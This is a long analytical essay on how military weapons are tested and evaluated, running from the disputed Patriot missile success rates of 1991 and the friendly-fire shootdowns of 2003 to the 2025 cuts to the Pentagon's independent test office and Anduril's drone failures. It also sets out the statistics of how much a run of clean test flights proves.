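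A computer on the ground steers the Patriot interceptor toward the Scud nearly head-on. A small onboard radar sets off the warhead, which throws out roughly 1,000 metal pellets. The warhead has to burst within 5 to 10 meters of the Scud to have a good chance of destroying it, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by members of an American Physical Society panel.

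A Patriot crew can control the system by hand or leave it to the computer. In automatic mode, their main choice is to tell the software beforehand which kinds of object to engage. The computer then picks targets and launches missiles, while the crew watches for mistakes and can stop it. This makes sense because a Scud covers about two kilometers a second, and a heavy attack would leave no time to discuss each one. But the crew checks the computer's target choices mostly on the computer's own display.

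Patriot gained its missile defense capability late. Davis (1992) testified for GAO in *Operation Desert Storm* that when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army owned three missiles of the newest type, PAC-2. Patriot also couldn't engage Iraq's lengthened Scud, because the Scud flew faster than the Soviet missiles the designers had in mind. The Army and Raytheon changed the software in less than a week, and by the end of January about 600 PAC-2s were in the region. But the Army had never used Patriot against a Scud before, so it had to test the system in combat.

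### Forty-one out of forty-two

Bush gave his figure at Raytheon's plant in Massachusetts on February 15, 1991. Critics, he told the workers, had predicted that results from the test range wouldn't stand up in battle. "You knew they were wrong, those critics, all along," he said in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Remarks to Raytheon Missile Systems Plant Employees* (1991), and he called Patriot "proof positive that missile defense works". He did add that not every intercept meant total destruction. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, once put the record at 33 for 33, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*

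Arms sellers shorten Bush's argument to the phrase "combat-proven". The argument has some merit. A war has real enemies and tired crews, and Sullivan's panel thought the Gulf War offered more realistic experience, and far more of it, than any test range could. But on a test range, instruments record every shot and someone other than the maker can judge the results, and both were largely missing in the Gulf.

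Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable ones existed, but American commanders left them off because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Crews relied on a "probable kill" signal. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* explains that this signal meant only that the interceptor had exploded near where the computer expected the target to be. The computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse fired at up to six times the required distance. Iraq's Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched were fired at debris or false targets.

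After the war, the Army office that managed the Patriot program assessed its own system's performance with Raytheon's help. The Army had paid the company $520,000 for this analysis by April 1992. At the start of that year, the office claimed a success rate of about 70 percent, based on two documents. GAO's staff checked both against the underlying records.

One document was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had filled in from telephone calls. In several entries, crews had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles. The manager told Davis's staff that the spreadsheet was only a tool for keeping up with events. The other document drew on one engineer's 24 days in Saudi Arabia. He reached the craters days or weeks late, often after someone had filled them in. His draft counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless there was damage on the ground, though some units had never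 looked for damage. A photograph said to show a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

The official figure fell in stages. The Army rows below come from Sullivan and colleagues, except for the 25 percent figure, which comes from the House committee. The last row comes from GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992).

| Date | Source | Claim or finding |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted (98 percent) |
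| March 1991 | Army | 96 percent success |
| May 1991 | Army | 69 percent success |
| April 1992 | Army | 59 percent success; high confidence in a destroyed warhead for 25 percent |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead for about 9 percent |

The House committee gives the Army's last overall figure as 52 percent. The Army's 59 percent is probably higher because it counts as successes four Scuds that Patriot had supposedly knocked off course or weakened without destroying the warhead.

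GAO's 9 percent amounts to about four of some 44 engagements. Strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it. For another 16 percent, or about seven Scuds, the Army had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close. For the rest, GAO concluded that the data needed to tell hits from misses did not exist.

Other reviewers were harsher. An analyst at the Congressional Research Service found that the Army's own evidence and methods supported a claim of one destroyed warhead, and an Israeli defense journalist testified that Israeli officers also credited Patriot with one. In February 1991 the president had cited the war as proof that Patriot worked. In April 1992 the Army told the House committee that Patriot had delivered "a miracle performance". It said it knew the system had been operationally successful but had no scientific proof.

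### What the television cameras caught

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public dispute by pointing out that damage in Israel had been somewhat greater after Patriot arrived than before. The difference was too small to be statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96 percent success rate. He then collected news footage, and in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol, 1992) he told Congress that he had found roughly 25 clear misses and one hit, which might have been on a piece of fuel tank.

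Raytheon and the Army were then claiming a success rate of at least 80 percent in Saudi Arabia. Postol assumed that a battery fired three interceptors at each Scud and that each had the same chance, p, of hitting. For at least one of three to hit 80 percent of the time, 1 − (1 − p)³ must equal 0.8, so p is about 0.42. At that rate, the odds against seeing one hit and 25 misses are more than 60,000 to 1. The exact odds don't mean much, because the clips were only what news crews happened to film and interceptors chasing the same debris don't miss independently. But if p were 0.42, the tapes should still have shown many more hits.

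The Army and Raytheon replied that the news footage was inconclusive. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) collected the objections from experts in industry, universities and government, though GAO did not do its own technical review of the tapes. News cameras took 30 frames a second, while the Army's test cameras took 120 to 250. A single camera can't show depth, and broadcasters may have spliced the tapes. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who used charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared at the April hearing, added that even a perfect intercept would appear to happen too late, with the burst behind the Scud.

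These objections are right about near misses. A Scud at high altitude moves about 70 meters between frames, so the footage can't show whether a Patriot burst 5 or 50 meters from the warhead. But Postol and his colleague George Lewis counted a clear miss only if the burst appeared at least three times as far from the Scud as the Scud moves between frames. The burst could have happened up to one frame before the camera caught it, so they could be sure of only two of those three lengths. For a camera looking from the side, that is still about 140 meters, and a Patriot needed to be within about 10.

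Sullivan and colleagues accepted this reasoning, though they did not remeasure the tapes, and one of the six doubted whether the bright dot leading the debris was the warhead. Postol and Lewis scored 29 engagements and found 28 failures, one case they couldn't classify, and no destroyed warheads.

Their score is weaker where they had to interpret flashes on the ground. When a burst covered the Scud on screen, or the tape didn't show the burst and the Scud together, they often took a later ground flash as a sign that the warhead had survived and exploded. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"*, argued that a disabled warhead hitting the ground at high speed would also produce a flash. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon. The three counted only eight of the 29 as plain failures, because those Scuds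 had caused extensive damage. They also said that in two engagements where the tapes showed only clear misses, searchers had recovered Scud debris with Patriot fragment holes or Patriot parts in it. Such debris would be good evidence, but the Army kept its scores for individual Scuds secret, so outsiders couldn't match them to the tapes.

A flash is the only evidence for nine of the 28 failures. Without them 19 remain, one more than the 18 out of 44 that the Army admitted. Another five depend on judgments that Raytheon's engineers disputed, such as whether a bright dot that came out of a burst on an unchanged course was still a live warhead. Without those as well, 14 failures remain, and the footage alone no longer contradicts the Army's final claim. But even the eight failures that Raytheon's engineers conceded are 18 percent of 44, which rules out the claim of 96 percent unless a Scud could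 count as intercepted and still cause extensive damage.

In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to settle the matter by comparing the footage with the Army's secret data. The Pentagon declined, saying another review would add little and be of little use for upgrades. Sullivan's panel concluded that a weapon's maker and its program office should never be the only ones to judge how it performed in a war. Stein and colleagues disputed much else in the panel's review but said they agreed almost completely with its lessons.

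### A third of a second at Dhahran

The Israelis attached data recorders to some of their Patriots. On February 11, 1991, the U.S. Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had drifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running, so the Scud was no longer in the middle of it.

The cause was the clock. Patriot's computer counted the time since it was switched on in tenths of a second, and converted the count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the result came out short by about one part in a million. That is harmless at first, but the error grows for as long as the computer stays on. Multiplying it by the Scud's speed, about 2,000 meters a second, gives the distance by which the gate is off. GAO's auditors worked out these figures:

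| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent. If the gate shifts by 20 percent in eight hours, it reaches 50 percent after 20 hours. Army officials had the data to calculate this but didn't. They assumed nobody ran a battery for that long, which made sense for a system designed to move every few hours in Europe. But in the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place to guard airfields and cities.

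The officials corrected the software and released the new version on February 16, the day after Bush's speech. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

On February 25, the battery guarding the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. Its range gate was off by 687 meters, so the battery never engaged the incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that the software had been in Saudi Arabia since February 24.

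### Friendly aircraft, 2003

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot had better software and a new interceptor. The Army again claimed a perfect record, this time with better evidence. An outside analyst quoted in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) objected that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches and only nine intercepts. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that only nine missiles had threatened areas Patriot was defending. Other sensors had observed eight successful intercepts, and the panel judged the ninth a probable success.

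Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22, 2003. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* says that the battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying back to his aircraft carrier, after the battery classified his jet as a ballistic missile. The Register (2004) linked the two shootdowns. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

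A British defence minister said in a statement that the battery had followed its rules for self-defense and that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). One contributing factor was the failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have answered a coded radio query. According to the ministry's summary, reposted on a forum in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the crew had about a minute to decide. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and these soldiers had practiced on generic threats, with little training in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

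So a person did decide to fire at the Tornado, based on a wrong label from the computer. The British inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, which FlightGlobal (2004) connects with the battery's communications equipment. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working alone, without the links to other units that might have corrected the mistake.

The Defense Science Board listed the poor performance of IFF as the first shortfall. Exercises had exposed this weakness many times, and the panel was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. The second shortfall was weak communication between air defense systems. The third was Patriot's "largely automatic" operation, which relied on crews trained to trust the software. That suited a mass missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles flew among some 41,000 friendly flights. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a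 missile, it would raise about four false alarms for nine real missiles. The panel asked for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also cautioned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

Two of the panel's members had been involved in the earlier dispute. George Schneiter had sent the Pentagon's refusal to the physicists in 1994, and David Heebner, by then a retired general working for General Dynamics, had accompanied the Army's chief witness at the 1992 hearing. Even so, the panel was blunt about the friendly-fire losses.

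### Did the claims delay repairs?

The evidence does not show that claims of Patriot's success delayed fixes or caused later losses. The Army began correcting the software flaw behind the Dhahran failure within days of receiving the Israeli data, while President Bush was still praising the system. GAO attributed the failure to the assumption about running times and the difficulty of moving software through a war zone. The losses of 2003 had other causes, and the weakness of identification friend or foe (IFF) was already known, so a claimed success rate could not have hidden it. The Army also kept improving Patriot's defense against missiles between the two wars. The claims did not create the 1990 rush to buy more Patriots either, since Raytheon's factory had moved to three shifts months before the first Scud attack.

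The claims misled Congress and the public about what Patriot could do, and this increased support for missile defense. The House committee worried that soldiers in a later war might rely on protection that didn't exist. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had also made overstated or unverifiable claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs.

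Patriot's 1991 record may still be linked to the 2003 shootings, since both involved classification failures. In 1991 its software often mistook debris for warheads, but the Army's assessment of early 1992 did not include a count of these errors. The Army measured success by the share of threatening Scuds stopped, so a Patriot fired at a false target did not lower the score. A count of false targets would have shown how far crews should trust the computer's labels, but no inquiry has established that publishing one would have led the Army to change its software or training.

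## Independent weapons testing and the case of Anduril, 1983–2026

In 1991, the people who built and managed the Patriot missile also evaluated its performance. Congress had tried to prevent this kind of self-evaluation in 1983 by creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees how the armed services test their weapons and reports the results to lawmakers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff by about half or more in May 2025. That same month, Navy personnel spent a night towing drone boats to shore after software from the drone maker Anduril left the boats stalled. Anduril says that such failures are a necessary part of making good weapons. The argument has merit, but it is much stronger for a prototype than for a product the company already advertises as ready for war.

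### The Sergeant York and the Bradley

Before 1983, the military services ran operational tests on weapons they had already chosen and wanted Congress to pay for. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), people worried that these tests were too weak and that Congress wasn't getting the information it needed. The Pentagon's leaders opposed having an independent director to oversee testing, but the Senate approved the position 91 to 5. The first director didn't take office until 1985.

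In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, members of the House and Senate armed services committees named two scandals behind the vote: the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that Ford Aerospace built for the Army (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

To save time, Ford built the Sergeant York largely from existing parts, including a tank chassis and a radar based on one from a fighter jet. The Army started buying the gun before troops had tried it in realistic conditions. But a radar that finds aircraft in open sky can have trouble detecting a helicopter hovering near trees. The gun did poorly in tests with troops in 1985, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. A weapon built from proven parts can still fail, which is also a reason to retest a commercial language model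 after it is built into a targeting system.

The fight over the Bradley, an armored troop carrier, came after DOT&E was created. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted testers to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The Army preferred gentler tests and computer models. In 1986 Congress required such "live-fire" tests, and it later assigned DOT&E to oversee them.

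The director approves the services' test plans for major programs and has a right to see the data. Before full-scale production, the director must tell the defense secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. The law also bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of their own product, except in jobs they would do in a war. But the director can't cancel a program. The defense secretary can buy a weapon despite a damning report, and can also shrink the director's office.

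### Hegseth's order

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), dated May 27, Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office, beyond what the law required, and that this work made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The order also ended the office's support from its contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that manages the Pentagon's raw test data and sells no weapons.

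Sources disagree about the size of the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a staff of 94 before the order, 82 of them civilians, and the order allowed 46 people in all. The lawmakers, citing slides from GAO, wrote that civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The table GAO published with those slides starts from 89 posts. Nobody has explained the difference, but the sources agree that the cut left 30 civilian posts. Some posts have since been restored.

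| Civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The list of weapons that the office oversees also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Before the order, the office had about three programs for each civilian post. With only 30 posts, it would have had almost nine per post under the old list, but it had just under six under the shorter one. GAO found that several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is supposed to replace or supplement some Black Hawk helicopters, dropped off the list, although the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren describes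 it as one of the service's highest priorities.

There is a reasonable case for a smaller office, since the services already have their own test agencies and GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes. Auditors also agree with Hegseth that the Pentagon's testing methods are outdated. In December 2025 GAO recommended that programs involve testers from the start, test in short, repeated rounds and get regular feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and parts of five more. Eight months later, according to the lawmakers, it had acted on none of them. That makes it harder to see the cuts as part of a plan to modernize testing.

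DOT&E's action officers, the staff who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they now had more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on the support contract stopped. They also feared that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The action officers have an interest in the size of their own office. Big weapons also take years to test, so one year of smaller staffing isn't enough to show how many faults the office will miss.

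DOT&E also lost rank, though this loss is less obvious. The order eliminated the deputy directors, senior executives who were closer in rank to the generals and admirals in charge of weapon programs. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the current director is trying to turn those jobs into supervisory posts one step below the executive grades. DOT&E mostly has to rely on persuasion, which is harder for someone the program manager outranks.

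Even a fully staffed DOT&E would miss much of what the newer firms sell. Its legal mandate doesn't explicitly cover the "middle tier", a fast track for programs the Pentagon intends to finish within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the services now use this track more, sometimes for technology that isn't ready. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, and its staff told GAO the services could use the track to avoid certain tests. A cheap drone the Army buys in batches may also never count as a major program, although Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic testing of autonomous weapons regardless of their price.

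Congress has pushed back, with little result so far. In the defense law for fiscal 2026, it told the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. It also wanted a report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of passing that year's spending law, but had not received one by May 2026. DOT&E's annual reports then disappeared from its website, and the lawmakers wrote that all the unclassified ones were gone by July 31. Those reports were one of the few ways outsiders could compare a company's claims about a weapon with an independent tester's findings.

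The lawmakers asked Hegseth whether industry representatives had helped decide which programs to drop. They also asked for any analysis by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, because the Pentagon had acknowledged that DOGE took part in the internal review. These questions were reasonable, but they aren't evidence that any company was involved. Hegseth's complaint about speed matches what vendors had been saying for years, but the administration was cutting offices across the government and didn't need a vendor to suggest this cut.

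### "We do fail … a lot"

Many of the newer firms think the Pentagon's basic approach to testing is wrong. Traditionally, engineers spend years perfecting a design, then put it through what amounts to a final exam. Software companies release a rough version, watch it break, fix it and repeat. Madeline Hart, who wrote a book with Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, defends using the software method for weapons in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*. She argues that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield, and that testing to failure helped the United States build better weapons than the Soviets, and faster.

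The traditional approach has expensive failures too. In April 2026 the Space Force canceled a ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) calls this "fail slow" and recommends that the Pentagon learn to fail fast, as good companies do. Those companies review each product at least every six months and drop the bad ones before spending much money on them. When a defense startup talks about failing often, it usually means that it will fix the product and carry on, but failing fast in GAO's sense requires a willingness to cancel the product.

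Anduril is the best test of the argument because it has failed in public and defended its failures at length. Much of the record comes from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, quoted in the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats off California that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for controlling groups of machines. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews were still towing them in at nine the next morning.

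A boat should probably stop when its software can't tell what to do, but other vessels could hit it if it stops in the middle of an exercise. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military in a follow-up report. They described an "extreme risk to force" and warned that people could die unless someone corrected and checked the software settings immediately.

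Anduril's competitors had trouble with boats too. In June 2025 a drone boat running software from L3Harris, another contractor, took off while still tied to its towboat, which capsized and put its captain in the water. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the safety lock by remote command. The fixes included a physical button to block such commands and a clearer display of the boat's mode, and rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. A month later, one company's boat stalled and another's hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

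The June accident is fairly good evidence for testing early, because investigators found a mistake that would have been worse in a war, and engineers changed the boats. It also shows that the argument for having failures on the test range depends on the range being safe for the people there.

### Altius and Ghost

Anduril's Altius is a winged drone that can carry cameras or explosives. The company has called it battle-ready and says it has sent hundreds to Ukraine. It delivered a batch to Taiwan in 2025. In a November 2025 demonstration over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a plane released an Altius that nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Another spiraled down in a separate test soon afterward. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* took its details of both crashes from a previously unreported Air Force test summary. On the day of the demonstration, the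 Pentagon announced that it was buying up to $50 million more of the drones.

Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. The company blamed a rotor problem and said it had fixed it. An Army spokesman told Reuters that the aircraft had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold. Then there was the summer. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* lists engine damage to an unmanned fighter jet before a planned flight, and a crashed interceptor drone that started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. (Sherwood News' *WSJ* puts the fire at a California airport.)

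Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war, and people familiar with them told Reuters that the first model couldn't cope with Russian electronic jamming. One said that the company had misunderstood how jamming and terrain would disrupt its flight plans. Toh and Ayoub describe drones from American startups in general as error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam. A Ukrainian minister said in late 2024 that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front that year were Ukrainian-made. That figure is weak evidence about quality, since an army that needs a million drones will want cheap ones from nearby.

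The evidence on Altius drones conflicts. According to Sherwood News's summary of the Journal's reporting, Ukrainian forces stopped using them because Russia could jam them. Yet in March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more, and its defence ministry later said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. Both accounts could be true if the later drones were better, or if jamming is less of a problem over the Black Sea than over the front line. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, says Altius has destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. Outsiders can't check this because Ukraine keeps its weapons' performance secret.

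The Army also found faults in Anduril's software. The company leads a team that includes Palantir and is building a prototype of the Army's next command network. In September 2025 an Army technology official warned in an internal memo that the prototype couldn't control which users saw what or track what they did, and that the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure. The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses. Anduril says the vulnerabilities were in a testing environment and that the team corrected them within weeks. If so, the review process worked as it should, because an official outside the company could examine the software and report its faults in writing.

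### What Anduril said in reply

Anduril answered the press in a long blog post, which Chomsky describes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said that it runs thousands of tests a year, with more than 200 engineers at six sites, and that reporters had picked out a handful of failures and left out the context. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote. In one Altius trial, it said, a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously, and engineers stopped the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew successfully two days later.

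The company admitted that Altius and Ghost had struggled in Ukraine. It said jamming there had left many drones hitting their targets only 10 to 15 percent of the time, so it kept engineers close to the front and redesigned Ghost based on feedback from Ukrainian soldiers. It also said, citing Army figures, that one brigade flew Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties and did "300 percent" better against its practice opponents than units without it. That comparison depends on what the other units had. If they had no similar drone, the figure mostly shows that scouting from the air is useful.

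The reply is persuasive about the recoil and fairly persuasive about Ghost, where a bad first model led to a better one, but it is weakest on the Eglin crashes. Anduril's spokeswoman told Reuters that the company pushes its systems "to the limit" to learn. But as Reuters describes it, the Eglin test was meant to establish whether the drone could take flight and conduct surveillance, which is a basic test for an aircraft that Anduril had been selling for years. The company was defending developmental testing, where failures are normal and useful, but a customer who has bought a battle-ready drone is entitled to ask why it is still failing that kind of test.

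Anduril also suggested that the stories shared a source. In December 2025, its chief executive went further, blaming established contractors in Semafor's *Anduril CEO*. Those contractors have a motive, since they might otherwise have won the contracts that go to Anduril. But even if a rival tipped off the reporters, the sailors wrote their own report and the Air Force wrote its own test summary. Semafor's interviewer thought that a company is doing very well if its biggest problem is that its products sometimes fail in testing.

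In September 2025, Anduril said its drone "wingman", a jet that accompanies piloted fighters, would fly semiautonomously from the start, letting it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). A prototype from General Atomics, the other company in the program, crashed in April 2026. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* attributes the crash to a glitch in a newly designed autopilot. Anduril won the Air Force's contract that summer (Novelly 2026, *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*). Around the same time, one of its rocket motors exploded at a test site in Mississippi. The company called this routine, while insiders said the schedule was slipping (Popa 2026, *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*).

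Anduril won a major contract despite a year of bad press. The Air Force may well have had good reasons, based on flight data that the public hasn't seen.

### How much do 30 perfect flights prove?

Reuters couldn't find out how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril's spokeswoman called the known failures isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and the company's blog post called them a "tiny fraction" of thousands. She also said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but didn't say how those flights had gone. Two crashes would be a failure rate of 10 percent in 20 similar flights, but 0.1 percent in 2,000. The rate also depends on what counts as a test, because checking a launch tube on the ground isn't the same as dropping the drone from a plane.

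But suppose a company does much better than that, and its drone flies 30 times without a single failure. Call the true chance of failure on each flight p. The chance of 30 clean flights in a row is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 30 times. If p were 10 percent, this would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. That's unlikely, but people do get that lucky. Statisticians usually ask which failure rates would make such a clean record so lucky that it would happen less than 5 percent of the time, and rule those out. For n flights the limit comes from solving

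(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the answer is roughly p = 3/n. With 95 percent confidence, then:

- 30 flights without a failure mean that the drone could still fail up to about 10 percent of the time.
- 300 flights without a failure bring this down to about 1 percent.
- To get to a tenth of 1 percent, the company would need about 3,000.

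The drone's true failure rate may not be 10 percent, and could be zero. But 30 perfect demonstrations, though they would convince a visiting general, are too few to distinguish a superb drone from one that crashes on average once every twelve flights.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the flights are independent. The Navy's boats were not independent, because they all ran the same software and one problem could stop more than a dozen of them at once. If all 30 had sailed perfectly that day, the result would have been closer to one success than to 30 as a test for a shared software fault.

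The calculation also assumes that the product stays the same. Anduril's spokeswoman told Reuters that its teams "push software updates in real time". A soldier facing a new kind of jamming would want that, but each update makes earlier tests weaker evidence about the current version. If a company tests each version on ten flights, a strict tester would start counting again with every release, and after ten clean flights the failure rate could still be as high as about 26 percent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30 percent, but it is less accurate for small numbers.) In practice, old flights still count for something, since a new menu on the operator's screen shouldn't affect the wings. But someone has to decide which changes matter, and Wood and Hamilton noted that this is hard to tell with a retrained AI model.

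Finally, test flights have to resemble combat. Ghost could have flown 300 perfect missions over a quiet range in California, and they would have provided almost no evidence of how it would perform against Russian jammers, whose operators were trying to make it fail and changed their methods when it didn't. Early use in a real war helps provide that evidence, which is the best argument for Anduril's approach. But Ukraine's secrecy and Anduril's choice of what to publish leave almost everyone else without the data.

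### The headset with no passing grade

The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), failed in a way that counting crashes would not have revealed. Under a contract worth up to $22 billion, Microsoft adapted a commercial product to show soldiers maps, targets and night-vision images in front of their eyes. The Army developed the headset in roughly the way that newer firms recommend, repeatedly asking soldiers for their opinions of early versions.

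The Pentagon's inspector general found that the program lacked a basic measure of whether soldiers would accept the headset. Suppose 60 percent of soldiers in a trial said they would wear it in combat. If officials haven't decided beforehand whether that is a pass, they will have to decide after seeing the number, with a factory waiting and a budget to defend. "Test early and fail often" has the same problem in general, because without a passing grade set in advance, officials can treat every bad result as feedback for the next version.

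In a 2022 field test of Microsoft's headset, soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, according to press accounts of DOT&E's assessment. GAO estimates that the program has cost $1.8 billion and counts three efforts since 2018, none of which has given soldiers a headset they can use in combat. Toh and Ayoub report that the Army has reassigned the contract to Anduril. The Army is also planning a new rapid prototyping program for a replacement. Anduril may well build a better headset than Microsoft did, but unless the Army writes down what soldiers must be able to do with it and for how long, the Army could easily end up with another one they can't use in combat.

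### Vendors grading themselves

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They came from an advisory board then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. "Reliable" means that a system has clearly defined uses and that someone tests it for those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Part of the principles' weakness is that they are hard to disagree with. A tester can't use them to decide whether a 10 percent failure rate is acceptable.

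In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit turned the principles into more practical worksheets for vendors. The questions covered whether the team had defined the task, a numerical measure of performance and a baseline for comparison, where the data came from, who might be harmed, and how to return to an earlier version if something went wrong. IVAS's managers needed to be asked about performance measures.

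But the companies were answering questions about their own products, which led to the missing details and dependence on vendors that the unit complained of in its 2022 review. Some companies probably had honest reasons for leaving things out. A startup may regard its training data as its main asset, and its engineers may not fully understand why a model behaves as it does. An official can't tell from a worksheet why a question was left unanswered. The Army memo on the command network was more useful because someone working for the buyer wrote it.

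The unit took the guidelines off its website in the same year that Hegseth cut DOT&E, an independent office, by half. The loss of the guidelines, a voluntary worksheet, matters much less than the cut to DOT&E, but a program manager who wanted to be careful now had less help from both.

### Wars without civilians

Officials also learn about military AI from the companies' films and speeches. In April 2025, a month before Lattice left the Navy's boats idling off California, Luckey gave a TED talk in which he asked the audience to imagine a surprise Chinese attack on Taiwan. In his first version, the United States runs short of weapons and fails. In his second, fleets of AI-driven machines all coordinated through Lattice drive the invaders off.

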